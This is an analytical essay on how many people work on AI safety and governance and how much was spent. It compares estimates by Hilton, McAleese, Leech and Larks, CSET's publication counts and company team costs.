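The careers organisation combined three methods to make a separate estimate for 2022. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the total at around 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters did technical research. He counted only people working directly on existential risk from AI, not those still training for such work or those whose research might help indirectly.

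| Method, technical research only | Mean | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, judged organisation by organisation | 196 | 76 to 536 |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 | 125 to 1,848 |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 | 110 to 552 |

Hilton combined these with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312.

An ordinary average would be 348. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single high figure, which suits guesses that could be two or three times too high or too low. The same calculation for governance research gives a little over 100, for a total of about 420 before rounding.

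The three methods are less independent than they appear in the table. All of them start from lists of much the same organisations, and two use public staff pages. Leech had looked at AI Watch and the Alignment Forum when he collected his lists in 2020, and McAleese took his 80 "others" from the forum. The second method adds a share of academic computer science to Leech's headcount, which put far too many people at MIRI and the Oxford institute.

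Averaging the three methods' results reduces uncertainty only if their errors are independent. Hilton assumed that each result followed a lognormal distribution. On that assumption, the three intervals would combine into one of about 155 to 535 technical researchers if the errors were independent, or about 100 to 820 if the methods shared all their errors. Hilton did not explain how he allowed for the overlap between the methods.

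Until 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours had given a total of 300 people, with about two-thirds in technical research. Hilton described the increase to 400 as an improved estimate and said that it did not represent a notable change in the number of researchers. Two-thirds of 300 is 200, almost the same as the 196 that AI Watch still gave, so the technical figure rose because he brought in other methods. Most of the increase came from Leech's estimate, since the geometric mean of the AI Watch and McAleese figures alone is 229.

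He had spent three or four hours on the first version and about two days on the second. He thought more work was pointless because the field was highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400. That level of precision is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but the error is too large for measuring growth from one year to the next.

Other 2022 estimates of 300 add little support. Todd published his revised figure in an introduction to effective altruism. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* pointed out that this introduction and 80,000 Hours' profile both relied on AI Watch, which omitted several active researchers and whole organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and Conjecture.

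### Estimates since 2022

In March 2024, Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what had happened to the figure of 400, which Vaipan dated to 2020. McAleese answered by increasing his 2022 total by 28 per cent a year, which gives about 580 after a year and a half. He suspected that the number in academia had grown faster. The 28 per cent came from his straight-line model of technical groups, so he was forecasting the size of the whole field from assumed growth in one part of it.

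In 2025 he compared the old model with his new count. The model had predicted 484 technical researchers for that year, about 20 per cent fewer than the 604 he found. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the new count included many groups that had existed in 2022 but were missing from the old count.

No count for 2026 lists the field organisation by organisation. In an article that refers to events of that year, 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. McAleese's total for 2025 was 1,100, including about 500 people in non-technical work. 80,000 Hours deliberately counts people outside organisations with a safety label, so the two figures don't imply that the field tripled.

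Todd told a reader of his newsletter he was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster but had not published them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the AI companies and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Both estimates could be right if most people in the field work elsewhere or if Olson used a narrower definition.

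## Counts of governance and strategy researchers

Governance researchers are harder to count than technical ones. McAleese estimated their number at 86 in 2022, with a range of 41 to 203, and thought this estimate was less accurate than his technical count. Many governance researchers work at institutes that also study other subjects, so an estimator first has to decide how much of each institute's work is about catastrophic risk.

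In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, first published by 80,000 Hours in 2017, Miles Brundage estimated that less than 10 per cent of AI policy work was specifically about highly capable future systems. Most of the rest dealt with nearer problems such as driverless cars and drones. If he was right, mistakenly including a tenth of the other work would nearly double a count of the work on future systems.

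Brundage also called the line between short-term and long-term policy "not very solid". In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked him which of the two took up more of his time, and he said he tried to choose issues that spanned both, such as AI and security. An estimator could therefore reasonably count him as one researcher or as half of one.

### From one large centre to several

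According to Farquhar's article for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the only large centre for AI strategy at the end of 2016 was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, together with the strategy centre Bostrom had started there. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was much smaller. A team at Yale and a few grant recipients were mostly working for little or no pay. Farquhar's figure of $1.5 million for strategy spending that year would have paid for about 15 people at $100,000 each, not counting the volunteers.

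The best yearly figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Oxford institute. GovAI reported five full-time researchers in 2018, plus 1.5 FTE of project managers, and a core team of seven researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020. Its annual reports describe the team in nearly the same words, so these counts are better evidence of growth than a comparison between two outsiders' guesses. But the increase is only four people, and the five researchers in 2018 were not all new to the field. GovAI dates its work to 2016, two years before it called itself a centre. The *GovAI Annual Report 2021* gives no headcount. That year GovAI left Oxford, became a non-profit and raised $3.8 million.

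Georgetown's think tank grew much faster. CSET had two employees in December 2018 and 53 full-time staff three years later.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of two centres at Cambridge, covered every kind of existential risk, so it could grow without adding anyone who worked on AI. The new researchers it announced in late 2018 were to work on foresight, biological risks and food security. It hired four more people in the winter of 2019 to 2020, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*.

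The other was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, announced ten years of funding, which would pay for about ten postdoctoral researchers across four universities. He expected most of them to start in April 2017. Some of the hiring in the trough years therefore used money committed in 2015, as it did with the Future of Life Institute's grants. The centre had a "broader remit" than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes ten projects, ranging from aligning AI with human values to studying AI's effects on democracy and the stories people tell about AI.

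Company policy teams are the hardest to trace. In June 2017 Brundage told Wiblin that DeepMind was advertising for a policy researcher. By January 2019, Amanda Askell was working on AI policy at OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019). She was also helping to find and train human judges for a technical alignment method, so she could be counted as either a policy or a technical researcher. Brundage had joined OpenAI by then or soon afterwards, while remaining a GovAI affiliate. GovAI had 21 affiliates and collaborators in 2020, including people at OpenAI, DeepMind and CSET. Adding up the organisations' published lists without checking names would count these people twice.

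The 80,000 Hours career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, which mentions December 2021, still says that "only a handful" of researchers took a long-term view of AI strategy or policy, compared with perhaps 20 to 50 in technical safety. GovAI alone had nine. The same page refers to the top 30 or so people in the field, so "only a handful" is probably left over from an earlier version.

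### How 93 became 86 or 55

McAleese's first version listed 93 non-technical researchers. A commenter cut the list to about 42, then added 13 people at two organisations that McAleese had left out, for a total of about 55. McAleese accepted most of the cuts but made other additions and ended at 86. The table reconstructs the changes from their exchange. It counts "a few" and "at most a few" as three, which gives a total one higher than the commenter's.

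| Non-technical researchers, 2022 | McAleese, first version | Commenter | McAleese, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two Cambridge centres | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | 3 | moved to technical |
| Existential risk initiatives at Berkeley and Stanford | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| GovAI, Center on Long-Term Risk, AI Impacts | 18 | 18 | 18 |
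| Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 56 | 86 |

The commenter was correcting the estimate of 93, so the gap between 55 and 86 overstates the final disagreement between the commenter and McAleese. Of the 31 people in that gap, McAleese added 20 after the recount. Ten came from doubling his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind. Another reader had told him that OpenAI had more than five people in this area, but McAleese gave no evidence for doubling DeepMind's figure, and his range for each company ran from 1 to 20. The other ten came from Google Scholar, where 45 researchers had tagged their profiles "AI governance" and about eight of them did not work at a listed organisation.

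The commenter thought the number of "others" was closer to four, and later gave revised figures of three for each Cambridge centre and two for the Future of Life Institute. Using these figures in McAleese's final table, with three people at CSET, gives a total of about 70.

Some of the errors probably made the count too low. McAleese listed five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. The center's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* puts its team at about fourteen FTE. Some would have been support staff, and others may have done technical work, but McAleese's technical table does not include the center.

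### Georgetown and Cambridge, line by line

The commenter objected to counting ten people at CSET because the centre "isn't focused on AI safety". McAleese replied that it seemed to have a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 people around them. He had found more than 20 publications from that year, about half of them related to AI governance, and he kept his figure of ten. The commenter had heard from someone trustworthy that the number of safety-focused researchers was well under ten, but did not say who.

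They used different tests of relevance. McAleese looked for work on AI governance, which CSET certainly did, while the commenter looked for researchers focused on safety. The topics that CSET highlights from its first three years are immigration, the AI workforce, semiconductor supply chains and translations of Chinese documents. A paper on export controls for chip-making equipment is AI governance by almost any definition. Whether it reduces existential risk depends on one's view of competition between the United States and China, and its author may have had no opinion on the question.

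McAleese's total is 79 if CSET counts as three people and 129 if all 53 of its full-time staff count. The second figure is too high, because the 53 include people who do no research. But CSET, which says it quickly became the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy, makes up only 12 per cent of McAleese's count.

For the Leverhulme centre, McAleese first estimated ten people, with an upper limit of 70. He then found 21 senior and ordinary research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. The commenter looked at the centre's page on the relevant topic and found five people, but one was already counted at CSER and another did not work on safety. McAleese settled on four. At CSER, he found three full-time researchers and four affiliates working on AI, and counted only the full-time researchers.

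The choice of whom to count at these three institutes alone can double the total, even with no change in their staff. Counting three people at CSET and three at the Cambridge centres combined, as in the first recount, would bring the total in McAleese's final table to 75. Counting all of CSET's staff, all the Leverhulme fellows and CSER's affiliates would bring it to 150.

CSET also set out to train people for government. In its first three years, 19 former staff and students moved into public service, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, left for a White House post in February 2021. Counts of researchers omit these people once they enter government, where they might have the most influence on policy.

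### Comparing Georgetown's money with its people

Open Philanthropy's first award to Georgetown was worth $11 million a year, and estimators who classify grants by the funder's aims count all of it as AI safety spending. That is about $208,000 for each of 53 staff, which is plausible for a think tank that also pays for large datasets and translations. It is $1.1 million for each of the ten researchers McAleese counted, and $3.7 million for each of the three the commenter counted.

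Nobody was paid anything like that. The figures are absurd because they count the whole budget but only a small part of the staff. The headcount left out dozens of people whose jobs were funded from that budget, so someone who compared the two totals might wrongly conclude that governance had plenty of money but could not find people to hire.

An estimator could make the headcount and spending figures comparable by counting all of CSET's staff or only a matching share of its budget. That share would be about $2.1 million a year if ten of the 53 staff are counted, and about $0.6 million if three are. Using either amount would remove most of Georgetown's contribution to the apparent growth in spending after 2018.

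### The three figures from 80,000 Hours

Hilton's three methods gave mean estimates of 151, 100 and 81 people in governance and strategy in 2022.

| Method, governance and strategy only | Mean | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 151 | 51 to 359 |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 100 | 48 to 268 |
| McAleese's count, adapted | 81 | 36 to 193 |

The figure of 81 is McAleese's 86 after small changes to how he had classified organisations, so it relies on his decisions about CSET and Cambridge and does not confirm them.

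AI Watch gave the lowest of the three figures for technical research but the highest for governance. Its two figures add up to 347 people, and McAleese's adapted figures add up to 348. The near match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the two counts differ mainly in which people they include under governance. AI Watch put 44 per cent of its total in governance, compared with 23 per cent in McAleese's count.

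Hilton included non-research staff if they seemed to work directly on safety or governance, but *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* describes an "uncertain boundary" between them and the people he excluded. His published total also covered advocacy, so it should be somewhat higher than a count of governance researchers alone.

### The 500 of 2025

McAleese's 2025 count lists 489 non-technical FTE at 45 organisations, nearly six times his figure for 2022. Government bodies that opened in 2023 or later account for 85 of them, including 50 at the European AI Office. Another 107 work at ten organisations that already existed in 2021 but were not named in his earlier non-technical count. Two of these, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, have 15 each and mostly study AI's present effects on society, work that Farquhar's rule against near-term policy would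 probably have excluded.

At the 12 organisations named in both counts, the number of researchers rose from 76 to 166. The Leverhulme centre accounted for 21 of the extra 90, growing from four to 25. A researcher who worked there objected that the 25 covered a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and that "maybe a quarter" were relevant to advanced AI. That would be about six people, so most of the centre's apparent growth came from a looser definition. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, including Ada Lovelace. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

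He also pointed out that more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now used the "AI governance" tag, up from 45. But researchers choose their own tags, and this one may simply have become more popular once governments began to regulate AI.

The 2025 table is a poor guide to staff numbers in earlier years. McAleese assumed that each technical group had always been its 2025 size. Applying the same assumption to the non-technical organisations gives 84 FTE in 2016 and 253 in 2021. The 2016 figure includes 25 people at the Leverhulme centre, although most of its research posts had not yet begun. It includes nobody at the Future of Humanity Institute, which McAleese listed only as a technical group. The assumption also gives GovAI 40 people in 2018, when it reported five researchers and 1.5 project managers.

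## Academic and company work that the totals leave out

Nearly all of these estimates leave out adjacent work. For example, a professor might develop a method for making image classifiers harder to fool that later helps someone control a far more powerful system. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech argued that such academic work was worth at least roughly as much as everything the AI safety field did.

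### Leech's formula

Leech's argument depends on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes existing systems safer, since a system that fails whenever its input is noisy is both dangerous and not very useful. Some research on the safety of existing systems will also help with much more advanced ones. Transparency research, which aims to reveal what a trained system is doing internally, was popular in universities, and six of the 11 proposals at the time for aligning advanced AI relied on it. Academia is so much bigger than the AI safety field that even small overlaps could matter.

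Leech wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

*C* is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and *S* is the share that goes into short-term safety. *CS* is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

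He multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He told readers to put in their own values before drawing conclusions. Purely as an illustration, suppose that *C* is 90 per cent, *S* is 2 per cent, *CS* is 5 per cent and *SL* is 10 per cent. The relevant share is then

(0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.0065.

That is 0.65 per cent, or 546 to 670 academics. Leech assumed their work was 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, so they would contribute the same as 109 to 134 researchers in the AI safety field. The table shows the result if some of the guesses are twice as high as they should be.

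| Example values | Relevant academics | Equivalent researchers after the 80 per cent discount |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 546 to 670 | 109 to 134 |
| *S* halved, to 1 per cent | 462 to 567 | 92 to 113 |
| *CS* halved, to 2.5 per cent | 357 to 438 | 71 to 88 |
| *SL* halved, to 5 per cent | 273 to 335 | 55 to 67 |
| All three halved | 137 to 167 | 27 to 33 |

Leech's headcount was about 150 people in technical research, while the better evidence for 2019 suggests 40 to 100 working full time. With the first set of values, the academics roughly match the field on either figure. With *SL* halved, they still match the lower figure but contribute less than half as much as Leech's 150. Nobody had measured *SL*, and it matters more than the other terms because it multiplies everything else. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the relevance of academic work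 would be close to zero.

He called the model conservative because it left out companies, social scientists and the university groups already in the field, such as those at Oxford and Berkeley. It also did not account for academia's senior researchers, its influence on students and policymakers, or its access to government money. Adding these would raise the estimate, but by much less than the uncertainty about the overlaps. When Hilton adapted the method for 80,000 Hours, the result had by far the widest interval of his three estimates.

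### Whether unfocused research helps

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else rarely help with its central problems. He guessed that the self-described field did about 70 per cent of the work by value.

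That would leave 30 per cent for everyone else, or about three-sevenths of the field's contribution. With the example values, this implies a discount of around 90 per cent if we use Leech's figure of 150 technical researchers, and roughly 92 to 97 per cent if we use 40 to 100. But the disagreement matters less for donors than these percentages suggest. Under the doubling rule, an extra dollar does 70 per cent as much good as the field's own numbers imply if Shlegeris is right, and 50 per cent as much if academia contributes the same as the field.

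Shlegeris also based an objection on Leech's own examples. Leech had listed useful ideas from academia to check that his model was plausible. They included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, and adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs designed to fool it. Shlegeris counted nine such ideas from two decades. Leech had himself judged two ideas from the AI safety field in 2019 alone to be more significant: that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of separate services, and that a trained system might develop goals of its own. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he happened to know about. That is a fair answer, but he still lacks much evidence that there are many more.

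Others objected to using a single discount. One reader, Vojta, thought research on a relevant topic might be only 10 per cent less useful if it was done without catastrophic risk in mind, but would not have been surprised by 98 per cent. With the example values, the academics would count as 491 to 603 researchers at a 10 per cent discount and 11 to 13 at 98 per cent.

Another reader pointed out that most mainstream research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, while nearly all of the AI safety field's work advances safety more. This is a serious problem for the formula. Capabilities research supplies 69 per cent of the relevant share in the example, and Leech counted its benefits for safety but subtracted nothing for making dangerous systems arrive sooner. He acknowledged elsewhere that one more academic would probably help capabilities more than alignment.

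The total number of researchers can also hide gaps in what they work on. If safe AI requires solving two separate problems and academics work on only one, the other remains just as neglected, however many academics there are.

Todd agreed with Leech's central point but said that it applied to most causes. For example, biomedical researchers have probably done more to prevent ageing than the few people who work on it directly, and 80,000 Hours normally left such indirect effort out of its neglectedness scores. AI safety would drop in a ranking of causes only if it benefited more from outside work than other causes did. Todd thought it probably did benefit more than climate change, because the effect is larger for causes that look very small. He thought it perhaps did not benefit more than research on how to set global priorities.

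Leech later summed up his post as "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He accepted that uniform spillover would not change the ranking of causes. But he thought people in the field still needed to know the absolute level, because thousands of capable people being about to start work on the problem would affect their plans. He also wanted someone to replace his headcount with a measure of how much people had achieved.

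His argument shows that outside work should count for something if *SL* is above zero, but it can't establish how much. The claim that two contributions are of the same order of magnitude is also easy to satisfy, since even the figure in the bottom row of the table is within a factor of ten of Leech's 150 researchers.

### Counting papers

Publications can be used to check Leech's guess at the amount of short-term safety research. Georgetown's CSET tried twice to count this research.

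Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups papers by the work they cite. They found 42 groups in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 per cent used a term such as "adversarial example", "explainability" or "reward learning". They kept 13 after reading titles, then read a sample of papers from each and dropped any group in which less than 40 per cent of the sample seemed relevant. The remaining eight groups contained 15,197 papers, less than 1 per cent of AI research.

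Their estimates of relevance imply that about 12,500 of those papers were about safety. The largest group dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Almost no papers on robustness appeared before 2014, and their number began to rise sharply around 2017, so this work grew rapidly in the trough years.

Toner and Acharya also found a group of 1,268 papers and books about the risks and future of AI, and judged 41 per cent of them, about 520, relevant. These publications are the part of their data closest to what people in AI safety would have recognised as their own field's work. They suspected that much of the work on reward learning was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Shlegeris's objection applies directly to such research.

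The second count came from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles released between 2017 and 2022, around 2 per cent of all AI research. Annual output grew by 315 per cent. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a rise from about 1,800 articles to over 7,000. Semafor reported that 5 per cent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, compared with 1 per cent of Chinese ones.

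According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was relevant to AI safety. They used these and 15,000 unmarked articles to develop 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, and trained a statistical model on the labels the rules produced. To find articles relevant to AI safety, they ran the model on AI articles with English titles or abstracts in a collection of more than 280 million scholarly works.

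Other researchers independently marked 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and they agreed with the first reader 75 per cent of the time.

In tests, 73.1 per cent of the articles that the model selected were relevant, and it found 79.8 per cent of the relevant ones. If it did equally well on the whole collection, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the true total would be about 27,500 (30,000 × 0.731 / 0.798). It probably did worse, because ETO drew some of its test articles from safety conferences and workshops, where relevant papers are common. When relevant papers are rare, false positives make up a larger share of the articles selected. If 30,000 articles are 2 per cent of the collection's AI articles from these years, there are about 1.5 million in all. Wrongly selecting one in a hundred of them would produce 15,000 false positives, half the published total.

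ETO says its definition is deliberately broad. It covers research meant to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. That includes work on bias, robustness and explaining a system's decisions. A reader of Leech's post, who was deploying AI in hospital radiology clinics, thought that more than 90 per cent of research on explaining AI did little to show how systems actually work. He considered it irrelevant to existential risk.

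The definition is also too narrow in places. It normally leaves out research agendas and is less likely to cover papers that mainly reframe a problem, so it could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into practical research problems and became one of the most cited works on AI risk. The definition leaves out most policy research too. Posts on the Alignment Forum are probably missing because the collection covers journals, preprint servers and similar venues.

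ETO's total averages about 5,000 articles a year, while Larks's review of 2019 includes about 50 pieces of work. If typical pieces in the two groups were equally substantial, and Leech's discount of 80 per cent is right, 5 per cent of the broader literature would have to bear on long-term safety for the two groups to contribute equally. With a discount of 95 per cent, 20 per cent would have to. The 5 per cent requirement seems easy to meet, and it is at least arguable that the 20 per cent requirement is met too. Neither calculation includes any benefit from capabilities research, so this is a better argument for Leech's conclusion than his own formula.

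The growth figures are less informative about the AI safety field. A rise of 315 per cent in five years is about 33 per cent a year, close to the 35 per cent that Todd's recollections imply for full-time technical researchers between 2017 and 2021. Leech expected academia to overtake the field eventually, but if both rates are roughly right, it had not begun to do so in these years. However, total AI research was also growing, and many of the articles would have appeared even if nobody had worried about human extinction.

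ETO's later figures can't extend the series. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, 30 per cent of them with American authors, or about 13,500. A later ETO version lists only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. American output was growing, so moving the period forward by a year should have raised the count. The fall must come from changes in the data or the method, so comparing the versions would mix those changes with real growth.

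### What universities spent

Estimates of academic funding vary even more than estimates of academic work. In 2023 McAleese estimated that governments and universities spent between $220,000 and $64 million a year on AI safety. The low figure covers only academics associated with effective altruism, and the high one includes others whose work might be relevant. At $60,000 to $100,000 each, the 546 to 670 relevant academics in the example above would cost $33 million to $67 million a year. McAleese's upper limit is therefore about what one would get by counting all of them without a discount.

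His best guess was $1 million a year, because he believed that funders such as Open Philanthropy already paid for most of the academic groups working explicitly on AI safety. He raised it to $11 million for 2023 to include a new programme from America's National Science Foundation, worth $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that, which leaves $7.5 million a year to add to any total that already counts its grants. The $1 million figure suits the trough years better because they came before the programme, but it is little more than a guess.

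### What companies spent

Companies are missing from grant records because they pay their own researchers. McAleese estimated the cost of four safety teams in about 2023 by multiplying the number of people by the median salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices, travel and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two non-profits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

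| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6m to $15m |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9m to $20m |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2m to $32m |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2m to $5.5m |

The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. If the errors in the individual estimates all ran in the same direction, the range would be nearer the sums of the low and high figures, $12 million to $73 million. The table also misstates twice Anthropic's median salary, which is $720,000, but correcting this adds only about $3 million to the total.

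The team sizes are more doubtful. In 2022 McAleese had counted 15 safety researchers at Anthropic and 20 each at DeepMind and OpenAI, the upper limits here. Those counts, with ten people at Conjecture, also give a total of $32 million, because the larger teams at DeepMind and OpenAI offset the smaller one at Anthropic. The total therefore depends less on his choices than the figure for any one company does.

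McAleese thought his estimate of company spending was probably too low, because companies like OpenAI spend far more on computing than the non-profits he based his multiplier on. He also left out every other company. ETO, which defines safety broadly, lists 326 safety articles from Microsoft and 241 from IBM between 2019 and 2024.

None of these figures can be applied to the trough years. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and Conjecture in 2022, and together they account for nearly 60 per cent of the total at the midpoint of each team's range. The two older teams were also much smaller in the trough years. Farquhar found four to seven safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. At his figure of $300,000 per person, they cost between $1.2 million and $2.1 million a year by the end of 2016, and less over that year as a whole.

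A rough figure for the following years comes from assuming steady growth from 5.5 people at the end of 2016 to the 40 McAleese counted at DeepMind and OpenAI in September 2022.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of company researchers | 8.5 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Cost at $300,000 each, $ million | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Adding about $1 million for 2016 brings the total to roughly $32 million over all six years, as much as McAleese estimated for a single year around 2023. Anthropic could add up to $4.5 million in 2021 if it had 15 safety researchers for the whole year. Higher pay could add more, since at McAleese's rates for DeepMind and OpenAI the average researcher cost about $500,000, which would raise the 2021 figure to $16 million.

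Company teams might have cost $8 million and university research $1 million in 2020. Together they would fill $9 million of the $20 million gap between that year's known grants and the 80,000 Hours estimate of $50 million. The other $11 million would have to come from donors who did not publish their gifts. That is close to what Todd probably allowed for such donors in 2019, so the $50 million estimate is plausible if all of Georgetown's funding counts.

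## The same organisations followed from year to year

Each December from 2016 to 2021, Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer whose reading Leech used for one of his lists, collected figures for AI safety organisations' past spending, planned spending and cash holdings. Because Larks recorded the figures at the time, they include groups that later shrank or disappeared. On these figures, the older organisations grew quickly until 2019, mostly because of MIRI, and had stopped growing by 2021.

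*Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of Larks's series of reviews to 2016. Larks wrote for donors and compared each organisation's research with its budget, much as an analyst compares companies. The series had ended by the time Gavin mentioned "the late Larks reviews" in *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. Gavin sorted the field by research agenda, which makes it hard to extend the older figures for each organisation.

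Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, gave money to several of the organisations and had friends at most of them. In the 2021 review, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered. These ties matter more for Larks's verdicts on research than for the budget figures, which mostly came from the organisations themselves.

Missing data is a bigger problem. The Future of Humanity Institute asked Larks to leave it out in 2017, did not answer questions about donations in the next two years, and said in 2020 that it could not share its finances. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hires staff for university groups, had its entry removed in 2018. An organisation that needs no donations has little reason to answer a reviewer who advises donors, so the richest organisations are probably the most likely to be missing.

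### What each organisation spent

A dash marks a year for which Larks gives no figure. Where a later review revised a figure, the table uses the revised one.

| $ million | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.75 | 1.9 | 3.75 | 6.05 | 7.5 | about 7.5 | Grew to 2020, then level |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | – | – | 1.45 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.25 | Grew to 2019, then shrank |
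| Future of Humanity Institute | 1.38 | – | – | – | – | – | Unknown after 2016 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | – | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1.1 | – | Grew, then fell back |
| Ought | – | – | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | – | Doubled, then level |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 | Grew from 2018 |
| AI Impacts | – | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.30 | – | Grew to 2019, then level |
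| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (£ million) | – | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.3 | Level, then grew |

The 2018 figure for the Center on Long-Term Risk covers its parent foundation. The Cambridge centre's figures are for academic years from 2018 onwards, and its 0.75 for 2017 is a budgeted amount. Larks's last review lists the centre's spending in dollars, but its figure for 2020, 854,000, is the same number the previous review gave in pounds. The 1.3 million for 2021 is therefore probably in pounds too.

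Six of these organisations have figures in dollars for every year from 2018 to 2020. Together they spent $6.8 million in 2018, $11.2 million in 2019 and $12.1 million in 2020, a rise of 78 per cent in two years. MIRI accounts for about 70 per cent of the increase. Spending by the other five rose from $3.0 million to $5.2 million, then fell to $4.6 million.

Spending fell in 2020 because of the pandemic. Several organisations told Larks that it had kept their spending below plan, while MIRI overspent, partly because it paid for places outside Berkeley where researchers could live and work together in quarantine. Neither change is good evidence of how many people worked on AI safety. Spending was more closely tied to staff numbers in 2019, at least at MIRI. MIRI (2019) put its spending that year at around $6 million, which agrees with Larks, and said that salaries made up the vast majority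 of its costs. A year earlier, it had forecast between $4.4 million and $5.5 million.

MIRI was unusual in spending more than it planned. The Center for Human-Compatible AI expected to spend around $3 million in 2019 but spent $2 million, and in 2021 it spent $1.25 million of a planned $2.2 million. Ought planned to spend $2.5 million in 2020 and spent less than half of that, because it hired slowly and ended its experiments with human participants. Estimates based on budgets announced in advance would have overstated the growth of both organisations.

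Staff numbers are much rarer than budgets. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had one full-time researcher in 2018, its co-founder Seth Baum, and hired a second full-time staff member in 2019. AI Impacts had two part-time employees in 2018, up from the one part-time researcher Grace could afford in 2015. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and its staff page listed nine researchers in 2022, although its spending more than quadrupled in between.

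### Checking the earlier estimates

Larks gives the same figures as Farquhar for MIRI's spending in 2015 and 2016, and the $1.9 million that MIRI spent in 2017 is close to Farquhar's forecast of $2 million. The forecast is better evidence that Farquhar's figures are reliable, because Farquhar and Larks may both have got the 2015 and 2016 numbers from MIRI.

Farquhar's omissions were small in dollars. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he listed at zero for 2015, spent $98,000 that year across all the risks it studied, at most 3 per cent of his total. The Cambridge centre, which he left out, had a budget of around £750,000 in 2017. Larks guessed that a bit less than half went on AI, which comes to about $450,000, or 5 per cent of Farquhar's forecast for the year.

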